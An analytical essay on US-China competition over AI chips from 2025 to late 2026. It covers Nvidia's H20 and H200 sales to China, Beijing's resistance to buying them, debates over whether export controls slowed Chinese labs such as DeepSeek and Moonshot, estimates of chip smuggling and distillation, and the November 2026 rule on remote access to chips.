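China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a Georgetown University analysis. In late August Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter to July and forecast none for the next. Kress said that $2 billion to $5 billion worth might ship if "geopolitical issues" were resolved. Bishop (2025), in *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity*, noted that neither Kress nor the chief executive, Jensen Huang, specified the issues or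 mentioned reports that Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. In the following quarter Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, according to a VectorShift summary of its November earnings call.

One popular explanation was that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had insulted the Chinese by saying on television that America was selling China "not even our third best" chips and that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Bishop thought the remarks had only strengthened people who already wanted Nvidia out, including the security services, parts of the bureaucracy, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. He accepted that many Chinese companies would rather buy the best technology than depend on Huawei, but pointed out that Alibaba hadn't wanted a regulatory crackdown either, and private tutoring companies hadn't wanted the state to destroy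 their industry. "Party and security forces matter more than market forces or corporate preferences," he wrote, and complained that too many people had dismissed Xi's signal in April.

### Bishop's test

One could object that Beijing was bargaining, refusing the H20 in the hope that Washington would offer something better. Huang was already lobbying for permission to sell China a modified version of Blackwell, the successor to the Hopper generation that includes the H20 and H200. He estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion that year and expected it to grow 50% annually.

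Bishop took this possibility seriously. In the issue of 28 August, he wrote that if Washington approved the modified Blackwell and Chinese firms bought it in bulk, the resistance to the H20 would turn out to have been "more of a ploy", and "my take is wrong". If officials still discouraged purchases of a much better chip, it would be hard to see how Nvidia's sales in China could recover. This is the best forecast in his coverage, because he named the event that would refute it. He also asked whether higher Chinese output of 7-nanometre chips, which are well behind Nvidia's best, would give Beijing the confidence to push Nvidia out faster. The Financial Times expected that output to rise sharply within months.

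### The H200 and Beijing's response

Washington never ran Bishop's test exactly as he had set it. President Trump considered selling China a Blackwell chip, the B30, but on 8 December 2025 approved the older H200, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. The sales carried a 25% surcharge and were limited to "approved customers", Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. The show notes for that week's Sharp China, Sinocism's *Trump's Plan to Sell Advanced Chips to China*, list "dubious claims" in Trump's announcement and a search for arguments in its favour. Bishop and Sharp were also waiting to see how many chips Beijing would let companies buy.

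The rule followed on 13 January 2026. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials would consider each application separately. The exporter had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. The testing requirement meant that chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the US, where the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

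德正 (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at $27,000 each, about $54 billion worth, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. 德正 also put the H200 at about six times the power of the H20. Beijing was much less keen on the chip. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already complaining in mid-December that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In January the government reportedly asked companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). It then told customs officers to block the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*.

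The Chinese government soon allowed exceptions. Wang and Delach report that it authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and considered requiring every buyer to take a quota of Chinese chips as well. In the Chinese official media and policy commentary they surveyed, supporters of buying said that China's main shortage was computing power. Opponents replied that Washington could cut off supply again, as it had with the H20, and that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. They also worried about hidden surveillance functions and about tying another generation of developers to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. These objections would apply to a Blackwell chip too, which suggests that the resistance was more than a bargaining position.

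Bishop adjusted his account in February 2026, in an interview on the technology talk show TBPN. He said China hadn't wanted H20s because it could now make decent inference chips, but it needed H200s because it still couldn't make the chips it needed for training. He said Beijing would let companies buy H200s to fill that gap while making sure they also bought Chinese chips. This was more precise than his August version, in which Chinese firms either bought American chips in bulk or didn't. Later reporting supported his prediction. In July The Information reported that officials would permit limited purchases of H200s for training and wanted companies to put Chinese chips first for inference. The total might be under 200,000, half the number in the earlier report.

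American officials caused some of the delay. The State Department held up licences in February, and Reuters reported only in May that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. The first H200s arrived in the quarter to 26 July 2026 and brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Nvidia reported that H200 sales rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, out of $107.6 billion in total data-centre revenue.

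| Quarter ending | Chips licensed for China | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 | None | 0% |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | About 0.1% |
| July 2026 | H200 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| October 2026 | Hopper generation, including the H200 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported H200 sales to China. At $27,000 apiece, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion, roughly five times those sales. Nvidia may not yet have booked the stockpile as sold, or intermediaries may have bought some of it elsewhere. Demand inside China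 far exceeded supply, and sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and didn't say if the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions are an obvious explanation, but there are others, so the halt doesn't prove that Bishop was right about Beijing. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Huang had resigned the week before, facing allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and that Washington had issued new export rules the day before Kress's statement. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and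 export controls.

### How far the test was met

The H200 is a reasonable partial substitute for the Blackwell chip in Bishop's test, which nobody has run. It was much better than the H20 and at least a generation ahead of China's own chips. If Beijing had rejected the H20 only to get a better chip, it now had one on offer, yet it kept most H200s out. That supports Bishop's view, as does the wider sequence of events. Washington relaxed its controls twice, and both times Beijing put up its own barriers, much as his "point of no return" implied.

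The bargaining theory could still be right, though. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in January 2026 that Beijing thought Washington was desperate to sell and could be pushed into further concessions. If he was right, Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell all along, and a refusal of the H200 wouldn't rule that out.

Orders for a different Nvidia product challenge Bishop's account more seriously. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a total list price above $35 billion. Nvidia launched the RTX Pro line with Blackwell chips, so Chinese companies may already be ordering a kind of modified Blackwell in bulk, though not the data-centre chip Bishop had in mind. As the H20 and H200 both showed, orders may not lead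 to deliveries. But if Beijing lets these cards in, Nvidia's sales to China will have recovered, and "bifurcated" will look like the wrong word for an industry that still buys millions of American graphics cards.

### The conference of July 2026

The other half of Bishop's argument, about free models and the rest of the world, came up again in July 2026, when China held its annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In *WAIC; Another order for AI; Kimi's new model*, Bishop (2026) reported on 16 July that Xi had hosted a welcome banquet and that Wang Yi had signed an agreement with representatives of 29 countries to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China had now founded an institution for the cooperation with the Global South that Xi had talked about in April 2025.

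Bishop also translated an article from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. It argued that closed models, paid access and restricted computing power keep other countries dependent on the few that own the technology, and that China wanted to explore "another order" based on open-source AI. This is very close to the strategy Bishop had described in May 2025.

The same day, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Bishop called it a "monster" and said that if the early reviews were right, it "could change lots of assumptions". He assumed that Moonshot had coordinated the timing with the authorities. That is possible, but he gave no evidence, and a company has its own reasons to release a new model on the eve of China's biggest AI conference.

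None of this measures how far the encirclement has got. Signing an agreement is easy for a government, and 29 countries is well short of "the vast majority of the world". A better measure would be how many companies and ministries in those countries run Chinese models, and whether they would switch if an American company offered a better one for free.

### Is it a race?

People who write about these events, including Triolo, often describe the two countries as racing for supremacy in AI. Loke makes the main objection to this description in DigiChina's forum. She thinks China believes it can win the competition by getting AI into use across its economy, while many Americans picture a sprint towards AGI. If the two countries have different goals, it makes little sense to ask who is ahead. Toner's observation that the readout never mentions AGI supports her view, as does Bishop's remark on TBPN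 that the Chinese government was less focused on AGI than on spreading AI through society. Calling the competition a race can also do harm, because an American government that wrongly believes China is sprinting for AGI may cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

The objection does not rule out competition. Xi told the Politburo that China must "seize the initiative and gain the advantage" in AI, which implies a rival, and the Chinese verb that Bishop translates as "gain" also means "win". China's lack of interest in AGI is also uncertain. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, another contributor to the forum, thought Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Two countries can also want different things from AI and still compete for the same chips, engineers and foreign customers. The dispute over Ascend was about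 whose chips the rest of the world would use, which both governments could care about without believing in AGI.

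## Early 2025 to December 2026: did chip controls slow Chinese labs?

On 27 January 2025, Bishop asked whether the American chip controls had failed or had been too weak, but did not answer. By 5 February, two American think tanks had published opposite answers, and the argument has continued through every major Chinese release since.

### The arguments of early 2025

John Villasenor argued in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025) that the controls had backfired. In his view, engineers with almost unlimited computing power have little reason to use it well, and by limiting Chinese engineers' computing power, the controls led them to find more efficient methods. He thought China would inevitably make its own leading chips too, and would then have both the hardware and the better algorithms. He also wrote that banned chips have a thriving black market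 and that a company can use chips in another country without owning them, both of which supporters of the controls accept.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that AI developers everywhere were already becoming more efficient. Over 12 years, the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If scarcity produced better research, they wrote, startups with few chips would be leading the field. Scarcity also limits how many experiments a lab can run, and most experiments fail. DeepSeek was also less short of chips than the argument requires. It had access to 10,000 A100s from before the controls and then used H800s.

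A rough calculation from RAND's figures suggests that existing trends explain most of the fall in cost from OpenAI's GPT-4 to DeepSeek's V3. Lin and Heim put V3 at GPT-4's level, and it came out 21 months later. Over that time, halving every eight months cuts the computing power needed for a comparable model by a factor of about 6. Hardware that doubles in value for money every two years cuts the cost by a further factor of 1.8. Starting from Altman's lower bound of $100 million for GPT-4, the combined factor of 11 gives an expected cost of about $9 million, compared with the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported.

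Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought falling training costs made the controls more important. CSIS quotes his argument that companies spend more on training when it gets cheaper, because "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". If so, better methods make each chip more valuable, and a shortage of chips sets a lab back further.

CSIS took the middle position that the controls came late and let some chips through but still hurt Chinese labs. Liang had told a Chinese outlet that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. After R1's success, DeepSeek had to temporarily stop accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it had more likely run out of computing capacity. CSIS also pointed out that Nvidia could sell every chip its suppliers made, so chips that didn't go to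 China went mostly to American customers.

The companies in this debate have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers and would have to bid against them for chips if the controls ended. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls. Brookings lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among its donors, though it says donations don't influence its findings. These interests are a reason to be careful with claims that only an interested company can verify, though they don't refute anyone's argument.

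### Bishop on the "known loopholes"

Bishop moved towards the CSIS position in March, just after BIS added 80 organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The first item in *US closes some tech export control loopholes; Support for private business; DeepSeek* (Bishop, 2025) explained that this closed "known loopholes" on chip sales to two Chinese server makers, Inspur and Sugon. BIS had listed Inspur Group in 2023 but left out its subsidiaries. It now added those, along with a Sugon subsidiary and Nettrix, which Bishop called an "effective cutout" for Sugon. BIS also put the whole Inspur group under a rule that covers goods made abroad with American technology.

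Bishop thought it "a question worth asking" why Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and her BIS had "refused" to close the loopholes. "Refused" implies a deliberate choice. He gave no evidence of one in the free text, though he noted that closing the loopholes would cost big American chip firms revenue, which could have been a motive. RAND offers another explanation, that BIS has too little money and too few staff. Bishop's complaint makes sense only if he thought tighter controls would work better, so he had partly answered his own question from January.

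### What would the labs have built with more chips?

A good Chinese model does not by itself show whether chip controls slowed Chinese labs. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind OpenAI. Without the controls, it might have been level or still six months behind, and nobody can observe what would have happened. CSIS speculated that China might even have been ahead, because before the controls its leading firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones.

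The available evidence is indirect, such as how often labs turn customers away, how late their models are, and what they will do to get more chips. A lab without enough chips for training builds a worse model or finishes it later, but even a lab with an excellent model may lack the inference chips to offer it to many people.

Chinese labs have also had several ways to get American-quality hardware despite the controls. RAND and CSIS describe most of the ways below. The New York Times reported the Alibaba case, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

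| Route | Example | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | Nvidia's H800 | Ban in October 2023, a year after the first rule |
| Stockpiling | High-bandwidth memory, after reports in July 2024 of a coming ban | Ban in December 2024 |
| Manufacture abroad | Hundreds of thousands of chip dies that TSMC made for Huawei | Stricter checks on chip factories from January 2025 |
| Smuggling | H100s, on a large scale by early 2024 | Enforcement |
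| Renting | Nvidia chips that another company ran for Alibaba in Malaysia | Licensing rule in November 2026 |

As with R1 and the H800, a model built using these routes is poor evidence of how controls without such gaps would work.

### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and a new design that lets it handle a million tokens of text with much less computation. DeepSeek's report put V4 three to six months behind the best models. According to Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026), it wasn't clear that V4 beat its main Chinese rivals.

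In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire took this as proof that the controls were working. His best evidence was DeepSeek's admission that it had too few chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. This fits Liang's complaints since 2024 about chip shortages. Trivium China thought scarcity had forced DeepSeek to get more out of its hardware but had limited its progress. DeepSeek was reportedly seeking outside investment for the first time, partly to buy more computing power. That supports half of Villasenor's argument, that scarcity encouraged efficiency, but the efficiency gains weren't enough to make up for the missing chips.

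DeepSeek optimised V4 for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. This shows that Chinese chips can run a large, modern model, but not that they can train one. The V3 report names the chips used for training and the V4 report doesn't, and American officials asserted that DeepSeek had used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The omission is suspicious, but DeepSeek might also have avoided mentioning any Nvidia chips, legal or not, because Beijing was promoting Huawei.

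Meituan, a food-delivery company, provides better evidence on training. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reported Meituan's claim that it had trained LongCat-2.0, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. The model matched those OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. If the claim is true, a Chinese company can get within months of the leaders without Nvidia chips, which is hard to reconcile with the more optimistic hopes for the controls.

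Open weights also make an inference shortage matter less, since companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can run V4 themselves. In mid-July DeepSeek was among the Chinese companies with a model in the top ten on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose a model and a firm to host it. A chip shortage may reduce DeepSeek's revenue without keeping many people from using its model.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

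Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model Bishop called a "monster", less than twelve weeks after V4. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 ranked among the world's top three models and came close to Anthropic's Fable 5, then perhaps the strongest public model. Arena.AI, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers, put it first. Amodei had not expected a Chinese lab to come this close for at least six more months. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. That was still expensive for a Chinese model, as DeepSeek charged about $0.87 for V4 Pro.

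Investors reacted much as they had to R1. Gordon reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, about as much as in January 2025, but that an index of chip companies fell only 1.6%. These figures look odd together and may cover different periods. Shares in Z.ai, a Chinese rival, fell 40% in two days, which suggests that some investors were worried about competition between Chinese labs as well as American spending on chips.

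Estimates of China's lag vary because people measure different things. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months comes from comparing V4's performance with that of American models. McGuire and his colleague Jessica Brandt put the American lead at about seven months, but neither explains the method. K3 had no lag on Arena.AI's ranking, but that ranking is based on votes for the answers people like and may not show which model can finish a long, difficult job. Comparisons of public models also exclude models the labs have not released. A six-month lag means a larger difference in ability when American models are improving faster.

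In April, McGuire had seen no evidence that China was catching up and thought the gap might be widening. K3 is evidence against that view, at least for public models, but it doesn't fully vindicate critics of the controls. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to K3's development. K3 may therefore show how much a good lab can do by renting chips abroad that it can't import.

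Michael Horowitz, another contributor to CFR's article, thought the gap was the wrong thing to watch. He argued that countries gain power from AI by using it widely, so a cheap, open, second-best model can be worth more than an expensive leader. In one week in July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American firms used through OpenRouter. That figure exaggerates the Chinese share of the market because it leaves out what the firms bought directly from American labs, but it shows that the controls hadn't stopped Chinese labs from winning customers in the US.

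### How much came from distillation?

Chinese labs may also owe some of their progress to American models. Horowitz cites accusations by Anthropic and OpenAI that DeepSeek used more than 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million interactions to extract Claude's abilities. He attributes all of this activity to DeepSeek, but American labs have accused several Chinese companies, so DeepSeek's share may be much smaller. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes similar allegations about K3, along with claims that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware.

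Sixteen million interactions is a lot for this purpose. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, a twentieth as many, in the main round of ordinary training for R1. But the total doesn't show how many of the answers were useful, or how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. McGuire says that distillation saves DeepSeek "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" in research costs, but he doesn't show how he arrived at that estimate. Anthropic is both the alleged victim and a competitor, so it has an interest in how much distillation is thought to have helped.

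The labs' behaviour is more informative. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot had switched to other American companies' models. Moonshot probably would not have switched if distillation contributed nothing. If distillation accounts for much of K3's quality, then K3 is weaker evidence for Villasenor's argument that Chinese labs can match American ones by using chips more efficiently.

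### Smuggled chips

CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy the H800 legally. By mid-2024 The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth over $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find the expected equipment.

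On 4 December 2026, after Huang's return to Nvidia, SemiAnalysis published a far larger estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues take their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it first goes. The category also includes ordinary servers that can legally be sold to China. But the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.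 They estimate that this trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would account for roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on private data, which SemiAnalysis sells. But the $11 billion alone is more than three times what Nvidia reported from licensed sales of H200 and other Hopper chips to China up to October. If the estimate is even half right, we can learn little from the Chinese models of 2026 about how labs would manage under effective controls.

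### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Villasenor pointed out in January 2025 that Chinese companies could use chips in other countries. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have partly addressed this, but the Trump administration abandoned it. Its replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the new rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

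Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. KIberblick puts this at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

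The limit is strict by 2026 standards but would not have prevented DeepSeek from training V3. V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of training would take about 155 days on 750 chips with the H800's processing power. Chinese companies might also spread their work over unlinked data centres, which would be practical for inference but much harder for training. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

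A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported, in the article carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai and Moonshot both expected delays. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned a November release for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said the model was late partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

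These are the clearest signs so far that access to American chips affects how quickly Chinese labs can work. But they are forecasts by anonymous insiders, and the existing delay came at least partly from distillation safeguards. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week, and said a new design let its 750 billion parameters match models three or four times the size. On Moonshot's usual schedule, K3's successor is due around January 2027. If it comes out then despite a real loss of overseas chips, the controls will look much less important. If it takes until the middle of the year, supporters of the controls will have a better case, though they will still have to separate the effect of losing chips from that of losing Claude's and ChatGPT's answers.
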